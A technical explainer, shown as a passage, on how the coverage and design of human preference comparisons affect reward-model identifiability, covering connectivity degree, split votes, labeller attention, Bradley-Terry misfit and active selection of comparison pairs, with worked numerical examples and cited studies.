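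When training and test pairs have the same distribution, the connectivity ratio should be 1, but UltraFeedback scored 0.0009 against its own test set, lower than SHP. Sampling error accounts for part of this. If 10,000 training pairs and, say, 2,000 test pairs came from one normal distribution with 4,096 features, the smallest ratio in the sample would be about 0.07. The reported value is about 75 times lower, perhaps because real embeddings are far from normal, or because the training and test pairs have different distributions. The differences in connectivity between datasets may partly reflect noise in the weakest directions.

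At values this low, the error bound is too large to be informative. For rewards between −3 and 3, 10,000 comparisons and a connectivity degree of 0.0009, the bound exceeds 50,000 at 95% confidence, even if we ignore R_n and set C to 1, whereas the squared error cannot exceed 144. The connectivity degree may still be useful for ranking datasets, but we would need experiments to establish that.

Different people and systems labelled these four datasets by different standards, so a model trained on safety judgements could disagree with Skywork's labels even if its training pairs covered every direction well. Relabelling all the training pairs with Skywork would remove this explanation for differences in accuracy. Repeating the test with a safety-focused test set would also help, since HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF should then have higher connectivity and better accuracy than the other two.

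Freezing the embeddings makes the calculation possible but limits how far the result applies to reward models trained in full. A larger class that includes the linear rewards cannot have a higher connectivity degree than they do, so Pukdee and colleagues suggest the linear value as a first check. A low linear value means the larger class also has a low value, but a high one does not guarantee the same for a full network, which can represent many other functions that agree on the training pairs. Training may never reach those functions, and the connectivity degree does not show which ones it does reach.

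*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), a later paper by the same researchers, gives further reason for caution. In its experiments, the chosen response in each pair was the best of several candidates. Using more candidates widens the margins but lowers connectivity. On synthetic data, the better-connected designs overtook the others by up to 10 percentage points once there were enough comparisons. With real responses to UltraFeedback prompts, connectivity again fell as the number of candidates rose, but the better-connected designs only caught up with the others. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that connectivity may matter less there because the test pairs were not spread evenly over all possible responses.

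## What better coverage cannot identify

If labellers judged every possible pair of responses many times, no direction would be weak and the connectivity degree would be high. Developers would know the preference probability for every pair, but they would still have to interpret it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60–40 split means a reward gap of log 1.5, or 0.41. But the same split can arise because people want different things or because most of them missed an important difference. The probabilities for different pairs may also not fit any single reward.

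### Stable disagreement or noise

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) examines what a split vote on one pair can mean. A vote for A counts as +1 and a vote for B as −1, and m is the average vote a person would give if they judged the pair many times. A 60–40 split for A determines μ, the average of m across people, which is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. It doesn't determine V, the variance of m across people, which measures lasting disagreement, or q, the share of judgements in which someone has no preference and picks at random because the form requires a choice.

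Saravanan and colleagues prove that the votes are compatible with every combination satisfying q ≤ 1 − |μ| and V ≤ 1 − q − μ². For a 60–40 split, V could be anywhere from 0 to 0.96. These four populations all produce that split:

| Population | Same person contradicts themselves | V | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 60% of the time | 48% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% always pick A, 40% always pick B | 0% | 0.96 | 0 |
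| 20% always pick A, 80% have no preference | 40% | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| Half pick A 80% of the time, half 40% | 40% | 0.16 | 0 |

Asking the same people twice determines V. Two votes Y and Y′ disagree with probability (1 − E[YY′])/2. The expected product is μ² when the votes come from different people and μ² + V when they come from the same person, so the two disagreement rates differ by V/2. Here different people disagree 48% of the time in every population.

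Letting people abstain distinguishes the last two populations, which repeating the comparisons does not. Many people would probably abstain if they could. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) reports that 31% of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes were ties.

Estimating V for one pair takes hundreds of repeated judgements, but estimating its average over a dataset takes only three votes on each of many pairs, two from one person and one from another. When the ten participants mentioned earlier judged the same pairs twice, they contradicted themselves in 32% of comparisons. To work out how much of their disagreement was lasting, we would also need to know how often different participants disagreed about the same pairs.

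The method assumes that a person's two votes are independent given their lasting opinion. If people remember their first vote, the estimate of V will be too large. The method also assumes that people with no preference are equally likely to choose either answer. If they tend to pick the longer one, the estimate of μ will be wrong as well.

If votes split because of noise, developers should average more of them. If the split reflects lasting disagreement, they may need different models for different people, and if labellers have no preference, they may need to ask a follow-up question. Saravanan and colleagues simulated all three situations with identical splits. A rule that used only ordinary votes chose the right action about as often as chance, while one that also used repeats and abstentions chose it reliably. They generated the votes from their own model, so the simulation checks the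 theory but doesn't show how real labellers behave.

### Why a third option helps

If each person casts only one binary vote, votes on other pairs may not reveal which groups exist. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, assume that each person has a linear reward with their own weights θ. They ask whether votes from infinitely many people, each judging one pair, would determine the distribution of θ. If half the people have weights θ and half have −θ, every pair splits 50–50, because σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1. The votes would be the same if θ were twice as large, or zero.

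The problem also affects uneven splits. Two people with opposite weights contribute the same expected votes on every pair as two indifferent people. A population with 60% at θ and 40% at −θ therefore gives exactly the same preference probabilities as one with 20% at θ and 80% indifferent. If θ favours long answers, a reward model that also favours them goes against the preferences of 40% of people in the first population and of nobody in the second.

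Now suppose people choose the best of three answers, with probabilities proportional to exp(reward). The answers are long, medium and short, with length features of 1, 0 and −1, and the weight on length is 2.

| Choice | 60% prefer long, 40% prefer short | 20% prefer long, 80% indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| Long over short | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Long over medium | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| Medium over short | 57.6% | 57.6% |
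| Long is best of three | 52.6% | 44.0% |
| Medium is best of three | 11.7% | 29.0% |
| Short is best of three | 35.6% | 27.0% |

The populations differ in how often people choose the medium answer. Neither group in the first population likes it best, whereas indifferent people choose it a third of the time.

Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem that Fox and colleagues proved in econometrics in 2012. One choice from at least three options per person is enough to determine the whole distribution of weights, under these conditions:

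- Rewards are linear in known features, and choices follow the exponential rule above.
- People's weights are independent of the prompts and responses they see.
- The distribution of weights does not have very heavy tails.
- The features of every option vary over an open region around zero.

The last condition is a demanding form of coverage that yes-or-no features don't satisfy. Adding a third option removes an ambiguity that coverage can't, but coverage is still needed.

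Binary votes can also work if each person gives many of them. Each person's own comparisons must then span the feature space, which would take at least 4,096 pairs per person with LLaMA 7B's features.

The impossibility result doesn't cover every mixture. In *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) consider two types of people, each with their own Bradley-Terry scores for a fixed list of items. If there are at least five items and the probabilities for every pair are known, both sets of scores and the size of each group are identifiable, except in a set of cases with probability zero. Five items give ten probabilities for nine unknowns, while four give six for seven. The exceptions include exactly opposite types. Populations close to an exception are identifiable in theory, but identifying them may take a vast number of votes.

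Chidambaram and colleagues tested their result on simulated people of three personality types, two of them exact opposites. Each person made one choice between phrases describing behaviour. The method, EM-DPO, alternates between estimating each person's type and training a separate language model for each type. Moving from two options to three raised accuracy from 51.5% to 58.4% for one of the opposite types and from 55.0% to 58.4% for the other. Accuracy for the third type fell from 65.1% to 63.4%. Training with the true types known gave 71% to 77%, and most of the gap to that level remained. A choice among three options also carries more information than a choice between two, which could account for some of the gain.

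A similar result holds when people's rewards for different responses are correlated. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) assumes that rewards across the population follow a joint normal distribution, and proves that pairwise comparisons can't determine the correlations but best-of-three choices can. For example, suppose responses A, B and C have equal average rewards and equal variances. Every pair then splits evenly, whatever the correlations. If the three rewards are independent, each response is best for a third of people. If each person's rewards for A and B are nearly identical, C is best for about half.

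Anonymous votes also give little information about how strongly people feel. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that the average reward across people can't be determined from such votes. Suppose 60% of people favour A by 2 points and 40% favour B by 6. A wins 53% of votes, although B's average reward is 1.2 points higher. A would win the same share if everyone favoured it by 0.12 points. The paper also finds that direct preference optimization follows the Borda count, which ranks responses by how often they win on average.

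A good overall fit can hide conflicting preferences between groups. The 2026 paper *Position* simulated two groups with opposing preferences over five attributes. The fitted weights were close to zero, and the mean squared error was 0.008 for the combined population but 0.06 to 0.07 within each group.

### When labellers miss the difference

Even if everyone wants the same thing, labellers may not notice what distinguishes two responses. Xing models the log-odds of a vote as b + ag, where g is the reward gap that careful thought would reveal, a ≥ 0 is the labeller's attention, and b is a leaning unrelated to quality, such as favouring the first response shown. With b = 0, a 60–40 split means ag = 0.41. The gap could be 0.41 with an attention of 1, or 4.1 with an attention of 0.1. The larger gap might occur when one response contains a serious error that is hard to spot.

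The Fisher information shows why more votes on the pair don't help. Let p = σ(ag), and let y be 1 if the first response wins and 0 otherwise. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to (g, a) is (y − p)(a, g), so one vote contributes

I = p(1 − p) [[a², ag], [ag, g²]].

The determinant is proportional to a²g² − (ag)² = 0, so the matrix has rank at most one, and more votes on the pair only scale it without raising its rank. The votes determine only the product ag, as with redundant weights in a neural network. The product was enough in that case because the reward depended only on it, but here we want g itself.

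Low attention makes each vote less informative even when we know its value, because the information about g is then a²p(1 − p). By Xing's lower bound, identifying the better response when the gap is 1, with at most a 5% chance of error, takes at least 4 votes at an attention of 1 and at least 325 at 0.1. An even split maximizes p(1 − p), but votes still give almost no information about the reward if attention is near zero.

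Comparing different pairs helps only if they share attention parameters. If attention is the same for every pair and b is zero, the votes determine all the gaps up to a common factor, so the ranking is correct but the scale is unknown. If attention takes a few values, loops in the comparison graph can determine their ratios, but still not the overall scale. Suppose labellers judge A–B and B–C quickly, with log-odds of 0.3 and 0.2, and A–C carefully, with log-odds of 1.0. The true A–C gap is the sum of the other two, so attention in the careful comparison is 1.0/(0.3 + 0.2) = 2 times that in the quick ones.

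If every pair has its own attention, each new type of comparison adds another unknown. Xing shows that, as long as no pair splits evenly, any rewards that rank the majority winner higher in every pair fit perfectly. If the leanings b are also free, any rewards fit.

Developers could use outside information to determine the scale by including pairs with a known gap, for instance by planting an error that experts value at 2 points. If labellers favour the correct version only 60% of the time, the log-odds are 0.41 and their attention is 0.41/2, or about 0.2. This helps with other pairs only if their errors are equally hard to notice. Showing each pair in both orders can remove a bias towards the first answer, but not a preference for a familiar format, which acts like an extra score for each response and can fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Xing also suggests recording response times.

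### Anchor judgements

Some reward models predict both an average reward and how much judgements of a response vary. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, assume that response y has a normally distributed reward with mean r and standard deviation s. The probability that y₁ beats y₂ is then

Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative curve. With means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8, this is Φ(1), or 84%. Doubling all four numbers doesn't change it, so pairs can't determine the scale of the means and standard deviations. As in the Bradley-Terry model, they can't determine the overall level of the means either.

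An anchor judgement compares a single response with a fixed standard. Let the thresholds be t₁ for "acceptable" and a higher t₂ for "excellent", and let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that a judgement of the response exceeds them. Writing zₖ = Φ⁻¹(qₖ) gives two equations,

(r − t₁)/s = z₁ and (r − t₂)/s = z₂.

Subtracting one from the other gives s = (t₂ − t₁)/(z₁ − z₂), and then r = t₁ + sz₁.

For example, suppose the thresholds for "acceptable" and "excellent" are 0 and 2. If 84% of judges call a response acceptable and 16% call it excellent, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1, so its mean r and standard deviation s are both 1. If the percentages for another response are 69% and 31%, its mean is also 1 but its standard deviation is 2. A direct vote between the two would split evenly and would not show that opinions about the second vary more. We still need repeated judgements to tell whether this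 variation is lasting disagreement or noise, because the anchors don't distinguish them.

The solution assumes a normal distribution and that everyone uses the same thresholds. Existing datasets rarely include such judgements, so Fang and colleagues created them from the scores of another reward model or a language-model judge, with thresholds at chosen percentiles. They report better reward models on four datasets where annotators disagree. But one automatic score per response doesn't measure how much people disagree about it. The fitted standard deviation may partly reflect how hard that score is to predict. Identifying the human variation directly would require repeated human judgements against the thresholds.

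### When no Bradley-Terry reward fits

Preference probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly when their log-odds add up to zero around every loop of the comparison graph. A mixed population can violate this condition even if each person follows the model. In the earlier example, the log-odds are 0.31 for long over medium and 0.31 for medium over short, so under the model they should be 0.61 for long over short, but they are 0.39.

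Pukdee and colleagues show that if the chosen response comes from a distribution p₊ and the rejected one independently from p₋, the preferences fit the model with r = log(p₊/p₋). Suppose a strong language model gives answer A 40% of the time and B 20%, while a weak one gives A 10% and B 20%. If developers always label the strong model's answer as chosen, the rewards are log 4 for A and 0 for B, so A is the chosen answer in 80% of the pairs that contain both. This reward measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to give an answer, which may differ from how good the answer is.

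Editing a rejected response to produce the chosen one breaks this independence, and Pukdee and colleagues treat that as a warning sign. The lack of independence doesn't prove that the model is wrong, because isolated pairs contain no loops and the model can always fit them.

If no reward fits, training still produces one. For a pair with true preference probability ω, a model that predicts p has an average loss of

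−ω log p − (1 − ω) log(1 − p) = H(ω) + KL(ω‖p).

The entropy H(ω) doesn't depend on the model, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(ω‖p) is zero only when p = ω. With unlimited data, fitting therefore finds the KL projection of the true preferences onto the Bradley-Terry model, which minimizes the average divergence from those preferences, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it. Changing the weights of the compared pairs can change the fitted model if no Bradley-Terry reward fits every pair, but not if one does.

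In an example from Xing, careful thought would give A, B and C rewards of 2, 1 and 0, but attention is 0.4 for A–B, 0.2 for A–C and 2 for B–C. People then prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 88%. Every majority favours the better response, but no set of scores reproduces all three percentages. The table shows the scores that unlimited votes would give under three designs, with C's score fixed at 0.

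| Share of votes on A–B, A–C, B–C | Score of A | Score of B | Predicted A over B | Predicted A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.98 | 1.11 | 47% | 73% |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.21 | 0.90 | 58% | 77% |
| ½, 0, ½ | 2.40 | 2.00 | 60% | 92% |

With equal votes, the fit ranks B above A because B wins more of its comparisons overall (64%, against 60% for A). Putting more votes on A–B restores the right order. The last design fits the pairs it includes perfectly but predicts that A beats C 92% of the time, when the true figure is 60%.

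More votes would not change any of these scores. Standard errors would shrink towards zero, but they measure distance to the projection for that design, and that projection may be far from the rewards people would give after careful thought. Leaving out a relevant feature can have the same effect, as in the earlier example where the model did not include length.

Pukdee and colleagues used simulated preferences to test whether the learned reward converges to the projection. They started from a known reward r* and altered the preference probabilities so that no Bradley-Terry reward fitted them, while keeping r* as the nearest one. The table shows the root-mean-square error in the learned reward and the average error in the predicted preference probability, in percentage points.

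| Comparisons | Reward error, model correct | Reward error, model wrong | Probability error, model correct | Probability error, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 6.9 | 10.2 |
| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 5.4 | 9.2 |
| 32,768 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 2.8 | 6.6 |

The learned reward approached r* about equally well in both cases, but the probability error stayed much larger when the model was wrong. This supports the projection result. Because the experiment kept the same target, it didn't test the theory's prediction that changing the compared pairs moves the target.

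Votes from Chatbot Arena suggest that the misfit can be small in practice, at least for rankings of whole language models. Xing analysed 15,001 non-tied votes on 74 pairs of models. Loops that no set of scores can reproduce accounted for 4.2% of the weighted squared log-odds, against an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). After allowing for noise, the best-fitting scores lost about 0.0013 bits of information per vote. The excess was largest for coding prompts, where errors may be harder to notice, but Xing warns that pooling votes across prompts and people could also create such loops.

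## Choosing comparisons that fill the gaps

More votes on the same pairs cannot separate the effects of two features that always vary together in those pairs. But developers can usually choose which pairs people judge, and they can create new responses when the existing ones lack a needed contrast.

### What to optimise

Statisticians call this problem optimal design. Each design criterion reduces the Fisher information matrix I to a single number, so developers can rank sets of pairs before collecting votes. D-optimality maximises the determinant of I, the product of its eigenvalues. E-optimality maximises the smallest eigenvalue, which measures information in the direction where the comparisons provide the least. A third criterion minimises trace(I⁻¹Σ_new), the average prediction variance on a chosen test set.

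D-optimality also limits the error for individual pairs. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a theorem that Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960. Let M be the average of δδᵀ over the votes and d the number of features. If a design maximises the determinant of M, then δᵀM⁻¹δ is at most d for every candidate pair. This is because moving a small share of the votes to a pair changes the logarithm of the determinant at the rate δᵀM⁻¹δ − d, which can't be positive at the maximum. When votes are nearly even, the variance of the predicted gap for any candidate pair is therefore at most about 4d/n, where n is the number of comparisons. With 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons, the standard error is at most about 0.40.

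Finding the best set of n pairs exactly is a hard combinatorial problem, so developers usually add pairs one at a time or in batches.

### One selection step

Take the earlier 100 comparisons, in which the longer answer was also the more accurate one 90 times. Their information matrix is

I = [[25, 20], [20, 25]],

with eigenvalue 45 in the direction (1, 1) and 5 in the weak direction (1, −1). A new pair with preference probability p adds p(1 − p)δδᵀ, which changes the determinant to

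det(I) × [1 + p(1 − p) δᵀI⁻¹δ].

Under D-optimality, the best next pair is therefore the one that maximizes the variance of its vote times the variance of its predicted reward gap.

Suppose two candidate comparisons both have near-even votes. In one, the first answer is two units more accurate and two units longer than the second, so δ = (2, 2). In the other, the first answer is one unit more accurate but one unit shorter, so δ = (1, −1).

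| Criterion | Before | After adding (2, 2) | After adding (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinant | 225 | 235 | 247.5 |
| Minimum eigenvalue | 5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Average variance, independent test features | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.204 |
| Average variance, all test pairs (1, 1) | 0.0444 | 0.0426 | 0.0444 |

The pair (1, −1) is better by the first three measures, even though its feature difference is half as large. But the pair is useless if accuracy and length always rise together in the test pairs.

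D-optimality and E-optimality can also rank the pairs differently. If people would choose the more accurate answer in the (1, −1) pair 95% of the time, adding that pair raises the determinant by only 1.9%, compared with 4.4% for (2, 2). The better choice is then (2, 2) under D-optimality but still (1, −1) under E-optimality. The D-optimal choice changes from (1, −1) to (2, 2) when that percentage rises above about 87%.

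Developers don't know p in advance, so they estimate it from the current reward model. Some designs avoid this step by using only the sum of δδᵀ, but *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that these are not guaranteed to be optimal, because they leave out how predictable the votes are.

### Active reward modelling

*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024) extended optimal design to ranked lists of answers, but left language-model reward models to future work. Shen and colleagues tested them the following year, using the inputs to a small network's final layer as features. In each round, they drew 500 prompts, formed 20,000 candidate pairs from ten responses per prompt, and selected between 125 and 1,000 pairs to label. They then retrained the whole network, which changed the features for the next round.

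To select a batch quickly, the method starts with every candidate pair included and calculates how much the determinant would change if each pair's weight changed slightly. It then keeps the pairs with the largest effects. Because it scores each pair separately, a batch can contain near-duplicates. A "past-aware" version also counts the information from earlier rounds.

Shen and colleagues used the Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness datasets with responses from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA 3 8B. The competing rules included choosing the pairs with the most even predicted votes, choosing those with the largest predicted reward gaps, and maximising the determinant while ignoring vote variances. For a given number of labels, reward models trained on pairs chosen by either D-optimal version ranked 500 responses per test prompt more accurately, picked a better response from the 500, and varied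 less between runs. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining improved the results further. Shen and colleagues plot these gains as curves but don't state how many labels were saved.

Another reward model supplied all the labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when human labelers are inattentive or disagree. The experiment measured overall ranking accuracy, so the gains may not have come from the directions that were weakest before selection.

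### Precision where it could change a ranking

D-optimality reduces uncertainty even where the ranking is already clear. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this wastes labels. Suppose the estimated reward gap is 2 ± 1.5 for one pair and 0.1 ± 0.5 for another. The first interval is wider, but it excludes zero, so we already know which response is better. Their rule scores each pair by subtracting the absolute estimated gap from the margin of error, then selects the pair with the highest score. The scores here are −0.5 and 0.4, so it selects the second pair.

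They prove that this can save many labels. In their example, each of d pairs tests a different feature, and every reward gap is 1 except one, which is ε. Always choosing the pair with the widest interval takes on the order of d/ε² labels to rank every pair correctly, while their rule takes on the order of d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these come to 10,000 and 200 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms.

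The calculation treats every wrong ranking as equally bad. But misranking two responses whose rewards differ by only 0.1 loses little reward, so the saving matters less for finding good responses than for ranking every pair.

Using earlier votes to select pairs also complicates the confidence intervals, because the usual formula assumes that earlier votes did not influence which pairs came next. To get a valid guarantee, one of Zhao and Jun's algorithms finishes by collecting new votes on all the pairs it selected.

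### When the representation omits the relevant feature

A selection rule can only fill gaps in the features its representation contains. Suppose the representation contains length and formatting but not accuracy. Two answers that differ only in accuracy then have δ = 0, so adding the pair doesn't improve any of the three criteria. The rule never selects it, even though such pairs would show how much people value accuracy. Random selection would still include them as often as they occur among the candidates.

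A representation learned from earlier votes may have the same problem. If accuracy and length were correlated in the first batch, the network may combine them into a single measure of quality, which would make the pairs that separate them look uninformative. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on informative features. Choosing some pairs at random would limit the damage, as would adding separate accuracy ratings to the features used for selection.

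### When random selection does as well

How much careful selection helps depends on the available pairs. Suppose every difference in accuracy and length is either 1 or −1, and votes are near even. If the differences are uncorrelated, 100 random pairs give both eigenvalues of the information matrix an expected value of 25, which is already the best possible. At a correlation of 0.9, random selection gives about 47.5 and 2.5. Choosing 50 pairs in which the features agree and 50 in which they oppose each other brings both eigenvalues back to 25, which is ten times as much information about the contrast between the features. However, finding 50 opposing pairs requires searching about 1,000 candidates. At a correlation of 1, no such pairs exist, so developers need new responses.

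In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared nine rules for choosing one pair per prompt from the answers of 30 language models. Under most of the rules, a language-model judge decided which answer was better. On each resulting dataset, they trained a reward model and tested it on RewardBench 2. They also separately fine-tuned a language model on each dataset with direct preference optimization (DPO) and tested it on four benchmarks. The table shows seven of the rules, with gains in percentage points over the starting model.

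| Rule | Pair selected | Reward-model gain | Fine-tuning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| InfoMax | Most uncertain comparison | 29.7 | 1.6 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two probably good responses | 22.4 | 2.3 |
| MaxMinLCB | A strong response and its closest rival | 23.0 | 1.6 |
| DRTS | One probably good, one probably bad | 31.2 | 12.7 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest plausible quality gap | 33.9 | 12.0 |
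| DeltaQwen | A large and a small Qwen model | 10.0 | 13.7 |

Melikidze and colleagues found that choosing the most uncertain comparison worked about as well for reward models as choosing at random, treating differences below 2 points as noise. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB did worse than random. Both methods come from research on finding the best option, so they often pair two strong answers, which provides little contrast. DeltaQwen, which always compares the same two models, produced good data for fine-tuning but poor data for a reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward-model result to this lack of diversity.

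DRTS and DeltaUCB, which select pairs with large quality gaps, beat random selection on both tests. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs gave better results than 60,000 random ones. Reward models improved more slowly and needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the complete dataset without active selection. These results don't show that pairs with large quality gaps add information in weak directions. An answer that is much better overall is probably better in several ways, so such pairs could strengthen the correlations between good qualities.

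*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) found no consistent advantage for active selection over random selection in online DPO, where the model in training generates the responses. Lee and colleagues' rule chose the prompts with the most varied answers, then the pairs with the largest predicted reward gaps. They tested four language models of up to 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's data and UltraFeedback, with several reward models and GPT-5 models as judges. Each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long with their rule as with random pairs.

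The main exception was Gemma 2B trained for harmlessness. With two of the judges, random selection reduced its average score on general benchmarks by 10 and 12 points, with large variation between runs. Active selection left the score almost unchanged. Oh and colleagues suggest that responses from the current model are usually varied enough for random pairs to work well. They tested only one active rule, which was not D-optimal, so their results don't contradict those of Shen and colleagues.

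*ActiveDPO* (2025), by contrast, reports that another DPO selection rule produced higher rewards than random selection across several models and datasets. It also argues that good human labels usually cost far more than the extra computation. When another model supplies the labels, a twentyfold increase in time is much harder to justify.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

Choosing among candidate pairs doesn't help if none of them contains the contrast you need. One solution is to compare responses to different prompts. Suppose technical detail varies little between answers to the same prompt, with variance 0.1, but its average level varies between prompts with variance 1. The difference in detail between two random answers then has variance 0.2 within a prompt and 2.2 across prompts. If votes are near even in both cases, a comparison across prompts gives on average 11 times as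 much information about the weight on detail as one within a prompt.

Sun and colleagues tested this with 40,000 simulated votes, six language models and Anthropic's two datasets. Reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs selected better responses from 500 candidates than models trained on the usual same-prompt pairs. To find out why, they scored ten responses to each prompt, then built one dataset from the two middle responses and another from the best and worst. When the responses were similar in quality, same-prompt training often failed and cross-prompt pairs helped a great deal. Cross-prompt pairs helped less when the responses differed widely. Random same-prompt pairs differed in quality about as little as the middle pairs, so ordinary datasets may often lack contrast. Shen and colleagues also found that cross-prompt pairs made every selection rule they tested more efficient.

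In these experiments, however, the simulated labeller was a reward model that scored all responses on one scale. People may not be able to say whether a good poem is better than a good program. Some of the information also goes towards learning the prompt shift c(x), which doesn't help rank answers to the same prompt. If specialised prompts get detailed answers and people also value those prompts more, the model may overestimate the value of detail. A developer who needs rankings within prompts should therefore test the model on same-prompt pairs.

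### Taking the best of N responses

Pairing the best of N responses with a weaker one widens margins but lowers connectivity. Pukdee and colleagues work out both effects for the case in which the rejected response is a separate random draw. Let F be the proportion of responses that are no better than a given response. If no single response is common, the learned reward gap between two responses is approximately

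(N − 1) log(F/F′).

For the same two responses, at the 90th and 50th percentiles, the gap is 0.59 at N = 2 and 4.1 at N = 8, corresponding to preference probabilities of 64% and 98%. At N = 2, both responses in a pair come from the worse half 12.5% of the time. At N = 8 this falls to 0.2%, so the data contain almost no information about how to rank poor responses.

Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when preference labels are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful. On UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but required twice as many generated responses.

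How many labels this saves depends on how people find the best response. A knockout tournament among 16 responses takes 15 comparisons. (It has log₂N, or four, rounds, which Pukdee and colleagues give as the number of comparisons.) Producing the 2,048 pairs this way would take 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times the 8,192 needed with N = 2. A large N makes sense if people can pick the best response at a glance, as they might with images, or if an automatic test identifies it.

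Developers can also change which responses they sample. The gap between two responses grows faster with N when more of the sampled responses fall between them in quality. In an experiment with safety data, sampling more low-scoring responses improved accuracy, and sampling more high-scoring ones reduced it. In school mathematics, sampling more high-scoring responses also reduced accuracy, probably because the model's answers were already strong and the test required distinguishing correct solutions from plausible wrong ones.

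The rejected response usually comes from the same N candidates as the chosen one. The better response then always wins, so no finite reward is the best fit to the votes unless the model limits its scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with such limits, the learned reward approaches the one learned from independently drawn responses as N grows.

### Editing one feature

Developers can control a missing contrast most directly by editing answers. They can correct an error without changing an answer's length, or shorten an answer without changing its facts. In the earlier example with 1,000 comparisons and a correlation of 0.9, the standard error for accuracy against length was 0.283. The table shows the effect of adding 100 near-even comparisons of different kinds.

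| 100 added pairs | New standard error | Ordinary pairs needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 0.270 | 100 |
| Accuracy changes, length stays fixed | 0.232 | about 490 |
| Accuracy rises, length falls | 0.163 | 2,000 |

Changing both features in opposite directions is more efficient here because it follows the weak direction exactly, but a single vote is easier to interpret when only accuracy changes.

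It's hard to change only one feature of an answer. A longer version may also be more complete, and a corrected version may sound more confident, so developers should measure the other features before and after the edit. Very small edits also provide little information.

An edited answer depends on its original, which may also break the Bradley-Terry form, particularly when developers label every edited answer as the winner without asking anyone to compare the two. If the editor tends to use certain phrases, those phrases will predict the label, and the reward model can learn to recognise edited text instead of accurate text.

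To reduce this risk, developers can edit some answers to be worse and others to be better, then ask people to judge the results. They can also include rewrites that leave the valued features unchanged. If people prefer the rewritten version, the editor has probably changed something else. Mixing edited pairs with natural ones also helps the model learn from the kinds of responses it will later score.

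### Preference strength and tree-shaped datasets

Developers can also get more information from each pair by recording how strongly people prefer one response. ResponseRank, a method from Kaufmann and colleagues, ranks comparisons within groups by a sign of preference strength, such as agreement between annotators or a quick decision, and trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to stronger preferences. Signs such as response time can be ranked separately for each annotator, since some people are faster than others. When a group contains only one comparison, the method reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

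On MultiPref, using agreement raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3 points, and the model needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the ordinary model's final score. This may not reduce the number of votes needed, because measuring agreement takes several votes per pair. Using annotators' own ratings of whether a preference was slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response times did not help, but annotators also had to give reasons and other ratings, which may have obscured how quickly they made the choice itself.

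Preference strength makes the measured reward gaps more precise, but it can't separate features that always move together.

In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) generated answers as a tree, so that several answers share an opening and then branch. They compared this with generating answers independently on conversation, mathematics and dialogue summaries, using about 20,000 pairs per task and GPT-4 as the annotator. After reinforcement learning, GPT-4 preferred the models trained on tree-shaped data in 74%, 63% and 58% of comparisons respectively, an average of 65%. Annotators could also skip shared openings, which reduced the amount of text they had to read by 21% on average.

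When two answers share an opening, its features largely cancel, so the vote depends mainly on what follows. The two answers then resemble an edited pair, except that nobody chooses which features change. This cancellation could explain some of the gain, but Qiu and colleagues did not measure feature differences. Their theory predicts that trees of answers with shared openings work better for varied tasks with limited data, and that independent answers work better in some other conditions.

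### A procedure for finding and filling gaps

Developers can combine these methods to check a dataset before they rely on a reward model trained on it. Suppose they have 1,000 near-even comparisons in which accuracy and length have a correlation of 0.9, but they expect the two to be independent when the model is used.

1. Choose the test distribution. It should include responses from the policy that will use the reward, as well as high-scoring responses from best-of-n sampling. Since training changes the policy, developers need to repeat this step as it changes.

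2. Compute the spectrum of feature differences. Solving Σ_P w = λΣ_Q w, with the training and test covariances from the connectivity degree, gives the ratio of training to test variation in every direction and not only the lowest one. Here the ratios are 1.9 for (1, 1) and 0.1 for (1, −1). With thousands of network features, sampling noise alone produces some small ratios, so developers should compare the results with those from two random halves of the same dataset. They should also include separately measured features such as length and accuracy, in case the network's representation omits one.

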